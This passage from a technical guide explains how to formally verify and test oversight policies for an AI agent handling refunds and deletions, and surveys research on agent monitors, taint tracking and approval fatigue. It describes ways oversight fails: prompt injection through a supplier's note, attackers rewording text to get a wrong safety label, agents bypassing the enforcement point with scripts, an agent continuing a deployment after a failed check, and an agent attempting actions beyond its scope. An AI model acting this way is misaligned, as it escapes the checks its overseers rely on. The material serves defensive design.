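Another way to find a misreading is to have someone write the minimum-oversight rules from the handbook without seeing the policy. Suppose a member of the fraud team writes that any refund worth more than $1,000 to an ordinary customer needs a manager:

```python
handbook = And(pay, Not(vip), amount + credit > 1000)

solve(domain, credit >= 0, handbook, by_card < 2)     # finds a refund
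solve(domain, credit >= 0, handbook, by_total < 2)    # no solution
```

The first query exposes the problem with `by_card`. If whoever wrote the rules had also written this minimum, it would probably have contained `amount > 1000`, and both versions would have passed. The minimum is also much shorter than the policy, so the owner is more likely to read it correctly. But a failed check shows only that the two authors disagree, and the mistake may be in the minimum.

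A more thorough method is for two people to translate the whole text separately. The query `solve(domain, level_a != level_b)` then finds an action that their versions treat differently, if one exists. They first have to agree on a list of variables, which can expose the ambiguity before they run the solver, for example if one of them has a variable for store credit and the other doesn't.

The two translators should come from different parts of the organisation, such as finance and fraud prevention, because close colleagues tend to share assumptions. They also shouldn't settle their disagreements between themselves. In MANTRA, a language model repairs one side until the conflict disappears, which works for producing test cases. An organisation that did the same would lose the evidence that its handbook can be read in two ways. It is better to send each disagreement to the policy owner as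 a concrete case and then correct the handbook.

Double translation takes a lot of work. MANTRA's two versions still hadn't passed in more than half of the test cases after five rounds, and weaker models did worse. In one trial during development, a 36-billion-parameter model got 11 of 48 cases through in 13 rounds. People would presumably agree more often, but an organisation might still reserve the method for the few sentences that govern its most consequential actions.

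### A file of decided cases

The owner's decisions are worth keeping. Each entry in the file contains a complete tool call, the level it should get, and who decided this and when:

```python
decided = [
    ({"tool": "refund", "amount": 600, "credit": 800}, 2,
     "A. Haddad's camera; head of finance, 12 May"),
    ({"tool": "refund", "amount": 1000, "credit": 0}, 1,
     "boundary case; head of finance, 12 May"),
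]
for call, wanted, source in decided:
    if formula_level(call) != wanted:
        print("contradicts a decision:", source)
```

This requires adding a line for `credit` to `formula_level` and using it to evaluate the new version of the policy. The same calls should also go to the running engine, as in the comparison of 85 calls. Every policy change then has to match the old decisions, or the owner has to make a new decision.

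Recorded cases can catch faults that no structural check would find. The ban on requesting payment for overdue bills had passed all of Yu and colleagues' checks before they replayed it against old conversations. Cases are also easier to discuss than rules, because people who disagree about the meaning of "large" may agree about the camera case.

Breaking the policy on purpose reveals a file that contains only easy cases, just as it reveals vacuous proofs. Millstone and colleagues tested their gateway against expected results written by people, then introduced faults into its logic. The tests caught all 23 faults that changed its behaviour. The shop can do the same by moving each threshold by a dollar and checking that at least one case fails, which will always happen if the file has cases on both sides of every boundary.

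Decisions can also contradict one another. Suppose the head of finance wants the $1,400 camera refund to go to a manager, but the head of customer service decides that a $1,600 refund to another ordinary customer needs only a log entry. No policy that is monotone in the total can satisfy both. One of the two heads may have made a mistake, or the refunds may differ in a fact that the stakes order leaves out, such as whether the shop has received the returned goods.

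## What a proof about single decisions leaves open

Even if the shop's policy now matches its owner's intentions and passes every check, the shop can still lose money or data without anyone breaking a rule. This can happen because the proofs concern one decision at a time and assume that the fields of a tool call are true, that harm does not build up over several permitted actions, that every action reaches the enforcement point, and that the people who approve actions look at what they approve.

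### Labels that may be wrong

The repaired policy sends every irreversible deletion to a person, but the proof concerns deletions that carry the label "irreversible". A separate variable for the truth exposes the difference:

```python
recoverable = Bool("recoverable")       # whether a backup really exists

solve(domain, wipe, Not(reversible), new_level < 2)     # no solution
solve(domain, wipe, Not(recoverable), new_level < 2)    # finds values
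```

The second query returns a deletion that destroys data for good, carries the label "reversible" and runs with only a log entry.

Suppose a language model supplies the label, and the agent proposes 20,000 deletions a year, 1,000 of them irreversible. If the model mislabels 2% of those 1,000, twenty irreversible deletions a year run without approval, even though the solver proved that every irreversible deletion waits for a person. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* irreversible deletions runs without approval is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which passes one half at the 35th deletion and reaches 87% at the 100th.

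The failure is hard to notice. Even if the model labels all 19,000 reversible deletions correctly, the 20 mistakes sit among 19,020 log entries marked "reversible", and someone who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding one. The model's overall accuracy would still be 99.9%, so the shop has to measure the error rate on irreversible deletions separately. To conclude with 95% confidence that this rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 irreversible examples without a single error. That calculation assumes the mistakes are random, but if the label depends on text that the agent writes or reads, an attacker can try different wordings until one produces the wrong label.

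The guarantee doesn't need a perfect label, though. It needs one that never errs in the dangerous direction:

```python
one_sided = Implies(reversible, recoverable)
solve(domain, one_sided, wipe, Not(recoverable), new_level < 2)   # no solution
```

This assumption allows a recoverable deletion to be labeled irreversible, which results in one unnecessary approval. The shop can satisfy the assumption with a few lines of ordinary code that return "reversible" only for record types on a short list that the backup system covers, and "irreversible" for everything else. Someone can prove that this code follows the list. The shop still has to assume that the backups work, but it can test this by restoring a sample.

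The same reasoning applies to every field that a guard reads. The table shows what one false value can do under the repaired policy, and where the shop could get a better one:

| False value | Oversight level | Better source |
|---|---|---|
| a $50,000 refund given as $50 | 3 falls to 0 | the amount in the request to the payment provider |
| an ordinary customer's $3,000 refund marked as VIP | 2 falls to 0 | the customer database |
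| no fraud flag on a flagged VIP's $3,000 refund | 2 falls to 0 | the fraud system, with no answer counted as a flag |
| an irreversible deletion marked as reversible | 2 falls to 1 | the list of record types with backups |

A trusted database doesn't help if the agent supplies the customer number. The agent can supply a VIP's number and send the money to someone else, and the database will correctly return the VIP's status even though the VIP isn't the one being paid. The code that computes the VIP field therefore has to identify the customer from the account that receives the refund.

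Some labels have no trusted source, because outsiders wrote the tools. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had Claude Sonnet 5 label tools by their consequences, using only each tool's name, description and inputs. On 100 tools not used to refine the model's instructions, its labels matched those of human annotators on the main kind of action for 90% and on the full set of kinds for 69%. The test set deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the rates for ordinary ones may be better. Yan's system sends an action to a person if its label is missing, invalid or low-confidence. This is the right default, but a wrong label with high confidence still triggers the wrong rule. The labels also describe what a tool can do in general, not what a particular call does, and Yan didn't test tools with deceptive descriptions.

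Another approach is to include the uncertainty in the calculation. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) assigns probabilities to the basic facts about an agent's run and uses the policy's rules to calculate the probability of the verdict. For the shop, this would replace "no irreversible deletion runs without approval" with an error rate, which depends on how the labeling errors are related. Suppose a harmful action gets through only when two labels are both wrong, and each is wrong 2% of the time. The rate is 0.04% if the errors are independent, but it can be as high as 2% if the same misleading description causes both.

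Treating the unknown as dangerous can also block legitimate work. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown", and blocked everything except "allowed". When the monitor received only part of the agent's records, the agent completed 76.7% of its legitimate tasks. Improving the data is a better remedy than counting "unknown" as "allowed", though an organisation with poor data will be tempted to do the latter.

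### A daily limit, proved by induction

Under the repaired policy, a $50,000 refund needs two approvals, but ten VIP refunds of $5,000 need none. Each decision is correct, so the log looks normal until somebody adds up the amounts. Rules about single actions can't prevent this because they don't refer to what has already happened.

The remedy is a running total. In the code below, `spent` is the number of dollars the agent has refunded today without anyone's approval. Once a refund would take this total above $20,000, it needs a person:

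```python
CAP = 20000
spent = Int("spent")

def within(total): return And(total >= 0, total <= CAP)

capped = If(And(pay, new_level < 2, spent + amount > CAP),
            IntVal(2), new_level)
after = If(And(pay, capped < 2), spent + amount, spent)

solve(Not(within(IntVal(0))))                       # no solution
solve(domain, within(spent), Not(within(after)))    # no solution
```

The variable `after` is the total once the policy has dealt with the proposed action. The last two lines form a proof by induction. The first proves that the limit holds at the start of the day, when the total is zero. The second proves that if the limit holds before an action, it also holds afterwards, whatever the action is. The limit therefore holds after any number of actions. A property that every step preserves in this way is called an inductive invariant.

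A bounded check covers less than the induction. txfence's *Formal Verification*, the documentation of a tool that limits agents' payments in digital currency, describes a check that multiplies the number of agents, the payments per agent and the largest permitted payment. Ten agents that each make ten payments of up to 1,000 dollars could spend 100,000, so the check finds that they can exceed a cap of 50,000. According to the documentation, a property that holds for the chosen numbers may fail for larger ones. The induction needs no such numbers, because the policy keeps a running total and checks it before every refund.

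Induction also catches a common mistake, which is to ask whether the total has already passed the limit instead of whether it is about to:

```python
late = If(And(pay, new_level < 2, spent > CAP), IntVal(2), new_level)
late_after = If(And(pay, late < 2), spent + amount, spent)
solve(domain, within(spent), Not(within(late_after)))    # finds values
```

This version still allows a $5,000 VIP refund when the day's total is exactly $20,000, so the total can reach $25,000.

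A failed induction step doesn't always mean that the policy is wrong, since the solver may start from a state that can't occur. Suppose the shop also stores the remaining budget in a variable `left` and compares each refund with that:

```python
left = Int("left")
step = And(domain, pay, amount <= left)

solve(step, spent <= CAP, spent + amount > CAP)          # finds values

def inv(s, l): return And(s + l == CAP, l >= 0)
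solve(step, inv(spent, left),
      Not(inv(spent + amount, left - amount)))           # no solution
```

The first query can return a total of $20,000 with $5,000 left. In practice the two numbers always add up to $20,000, but the solver can't use this fact until someone states it. The stronger invariant `inv` includes it. `inv` holds at the start of the day, every refund preserves it, and it implies that the total never exceeds the limit. Finding such an invariant is often the hardest part of a proof about sequences.

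Escalation monotonicity still holds under the new rule. The query `find_drop(capped, by_fields)` has no solution because `spent` is the same for both actions, so the query compares them at the same moment. Over the course of a day, the limit can still let a $5,000 VIP refund run in the morning and make a $200 refund wait in the evening, as intended.

The induction assumes that each refund finishes before the next begins. If the total is $16,000 and two refunds of $4,000 arrive together, the engine may approve both because each is within the limit on its own, which brings the total to $24,000. The enforcement point therefore has to make the decision and reserve the amount in one uninterrupted step. It should also reserve the amount before it pays, because otherwise a crash between payment and recording would leave the recorded total too low.

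A daily limit also restarts at midnight, so an agent could refund $20,000 at 11.59 pm and another $20,000 two minutes later. The total can't exceed $40,000 in any 24-hour period, because the period spans at most two calendar days. A shop that wants to limit refunds to $20,000 in any 24 hours needs a rolling window. And the limit covers only refunds made without approval, so a careless approver can still let through any amount.

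### Rules about what led to an action

Some harmful sequences of actions have no running total to check. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary figures. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent fill `report.csv` with the individual invoice entries. The agent then requests approval to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and the action is forbidden only because of the file's history.

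PCAS, the system in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (February 2026), records that history. Its developers have since renamed it FORGE: Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, give the October revision of the same paper. The system builds a graph whose nodes are messages, tool calls and results. An edge runs from one event to a later one that may depend on it. Before an action runs, the system follows the edges backwards to collect everything that could have influenced it. It then applies rules in Datalog, a logic language that allows recursive definitions. In plain words, one policy reads:

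```
an event is tainted    if it reads untrusted input
an event is tainted    if it depends on a tainted event
deny an action         if it sends data outside the company,
                       is tainted and carries a secret
```

The second line lets the taint spread through any number of steps, so the rule still applies if the agent summarises a document, saves the summary and attaches it an hour later. Datalog evaluation always finishes, so the monitor never has to handle an "unknown" result. In tests with 32 agents running at once, a typical decision took less than a millisecond.

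The graph errs on the side of caution. A language model's message depends on every earlier message in its conversation, because nobody can tell which ones influenced it. Extra edges can only cause unnecessary blocking, whereas a missing edge can hide a violation. The price shows in Palumbo and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
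|---|---|---|
| The user's request repeated after each tool result | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| The same, with only tools that fit the request | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| The same repetition, with rules on where each argument came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| The same repetition, with no consequential action after untrusted input | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The rules in the third row depend on whether the user requested the action and where its target came from, so the agent can keep working after it has read something untrusted. They still prevent the agent from completing a fifth of the ordinary tasks.

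Enforcement helped in customer service. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that the February version raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% and that no run with the monitor in place broke a rule. The absence of violations follows almost by definition, since the monitor blocks whatever its own rules forbid. Task success is a more informative measure. In the October tests with three recent models, it rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks of τ²-bench and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks, probably because a blocked agent receives an explanation and can try again. One of the models did slightly worse on the airline tasks.

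*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) offers six standard forms for rules about the whole run, including absence (a step never happens), precedence (one step requires an earlier one) and response (one step requires a later one). A variable can tie two steps to the same value. For example, the shop could require an export of a customer's data before any irreversible deletion of that customer's records, and an export for a different customer wouldn't count.

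VIGIL also uses Z3, but interprets its answers the opposite way. It gives the solver the recorded facts of the run together with the requirement, so "unsatisfiable" means that the run broke the rule, and the unsatisfiable core identifies the offending call. A precedence rule can block a call before it runs, but a response rule can fail only at the end of the run, too late to block anything. Each answer applies to one actual run, whereas the induction covered every possible day, but this method does not require anyone to find an invariant.

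Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs. It found 69 of the 72 runs that broke a rule and raised 8 false alarms on the 80 that didn't. Progent, which checks each call separately, found 40 and raised 47 false alarms. A language model that read each run in full found 48 and raised 5 false alarms. The developers had chosen these runs for their own purpose, and most violations involved several calls. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL and the language model had nearly equal F1 scores of 94.2% and 94.1%.

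In a further 216 runs with published instructions and scripts for agents, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, of which 34 were real violations. One set of instructions, from the software company Databricks, required the agent to stop if a command-line program was older than a certain version. The version check failed, but the agent continued the deployment anyway.

VIGIL's mistakes come from how actions are recorded and how rules are translated. In one missed case, the agent ran a script that wrote an archive and deleted the original without the integrity check that the policy required in between. Both steps happened inside the script, so the record contained only one call. In one false alarm, the language model that translates the rules had dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk calendar changes, so VIGIL flagged the move of a single appointment.

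Some violations are hard to detect without combining several kinds of evidence. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans medical evacuation flights. The agent obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, edits the cargo list so that a free-text note mentions ammunition, and proposes to cross. Each call is permissible alone, but a marked aircraft may not carry ammunition. The paper uses separate monitors for place, time and text. In its simulations, the three together stopped every attack with no observed false alarms, while any one or two of them let a substantial share through.

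They also point out an encoding error that produces no warning. A single call can make several facts true at once, for example when it opens a channel and moves a record. If a monitor processes these facts as successive steps, the run becomes longer and every rule with a time window covers the wrong period.

### Actions that never reach the policy

These rules apply only to actions that the enforcement point intercepts. If the shop's agent may run scripts, it can write one that contacts the payment provider directly, and the policy then checks only a harmless-looking command. In Palumbo and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, the few attacks that still took effect used the agent's final written answer, which their system didn't intercept. Their system also doesn't cover raw network connections. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in the company's own use,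 its agent has attempted actions outside its authorised scope.

An action that bypasses the policy takes effect without a decision. The shop can check for this every day by comparing the payment provider's list of refunds with the enforcement point's log. A refund that appears only in the provider's list bypassed the policy.

Prevention is better, and the simplest method is to keep the payment credential away from the agent. Palumbo and colleagues' monitor can add a credential to a web request after allowing the request, so a script that contacts the provider directly has nothing to log in with. This protects the shop only if no copy of the credential remains in a configuration file or an old message that the agent can read.

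A proof can also cover the software around the model. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, May 2026) verifies PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. It represents the language model as a procedure that may return any action of the declared types, so the result doesn't depend on how the model behaves or was trained. The verification language Dafny checks that the framework starts in a permitted state and that every step keeps it in one, which is the same induction as for the daily limit. A second proof connects this abstract description to a detailed model of the framework. Language models wrote the specification and the proofs under restrictions meant to stop the specification from merely restating the code.

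The guarantee assumes that every effect on the outside world passes through the verified interface, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. It doesn't cover faults in Python, the operating system or the hardware. They recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which limits what a process can reach, and mention a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. A sandbox therefore reduces the damage from a bypass but doesn't prove that no bypass exists.

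### Approvals that nobody considers

A level 2 decision guarantees that a person approved the action, but not that the person read the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

An approval rate near 100% can be a sign that users approve requests without checking them, but it can also mean that most requests are harmless. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. To separate the two explanations, the company had a research firm pay 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt appeared early in a session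 and about 5% when it followed 50 or more other prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with its own classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also in a test environment, with nothing of their own to lose. People might take more care with their employer's money, but they would have to be several times as careful before a proof about level 2 meant much.

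*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure.

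Better prompts help. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four displays and asked each of them to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| the exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| also the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
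| the same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in any form. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, since after statistical adjustment it ranges from 20 points better to 4 points worse. Even with the best display, people approved a quarter of the unsafe requests, and half of all requests in the test were unsafe. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long series of ordinary ones, which is closer to real work and may explain why they did so much worse.

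Adding a second approver to a weak review less than doubles the share of dangerous requests it catches. If each approver independently catches 13.6%, the two together catch 25%, but if the second approves because the first did, they still catch only 13.6%.

A policy that escalates more can catch fewer dangerous actions. Suppose four harmful actions occur in a shift. A narrow policy sends the approver 20 requests, including three of the harmful actions. A broad policy sends 100, including all four, with two in the first 50 requests and two in the last 50. If the approver catches 17% of harmful actions early on and 5% after 50 prompts, the narrow policy stops 0.51 harmful actions on average and the broad one at most 0.44. These rates come from coding, and the shop's would differ, but a similar decline could explain why safety in *Oversight Has a Capacity* was highest when only some actions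 went to a person.

Fewer prompts aren't enough either. Yan compared three ways of supervising a simulated agent, with 113 participants who had no professional software background. One group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. This reduced the prompts from 18 to about 11 per session, but the group's rate of blocking actions that went beyond the user's request was 20 percentage points lower than that of a group that reviewed every action individually. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran did so because a person approved them. "Ask" feels cautious to whoever writes the rule, but it only postpones the decision until the person is busier. If the shop already knows that it never wants some kind of action, its policy should block that action.

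The enforcement point can verify part of the approval process. It can require that two approvals come from different people and that the action it runs has exactly the arguments they saw. If the agent changes an argument, such as the amount, after approval, the request has to start again. The facts shown to approvers should come from the system's own records, because an agent influenced by an attacker would describe its action misleadingly.

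The shop can't prove that approvers pay attention, but it can measure whether they do. Following the design of Anthropic's study, it can occasionally insert a harmless request that any careful reader would refuse, then record how many approvers refuse it. The result may show that a higher level gives less protection. Suppose the shop runs an automated check on refunds at level 1 and drops it at level 2, where a person decides. With the rates from Anthropic's study, level 1 would stop 89% of dangerous actions and level 2 about 14%, so a policy proved monotonic would give the largest refunds the weakest protection. Keeping the automated check at every level avoids this. In the study, the classifier and the testers together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.
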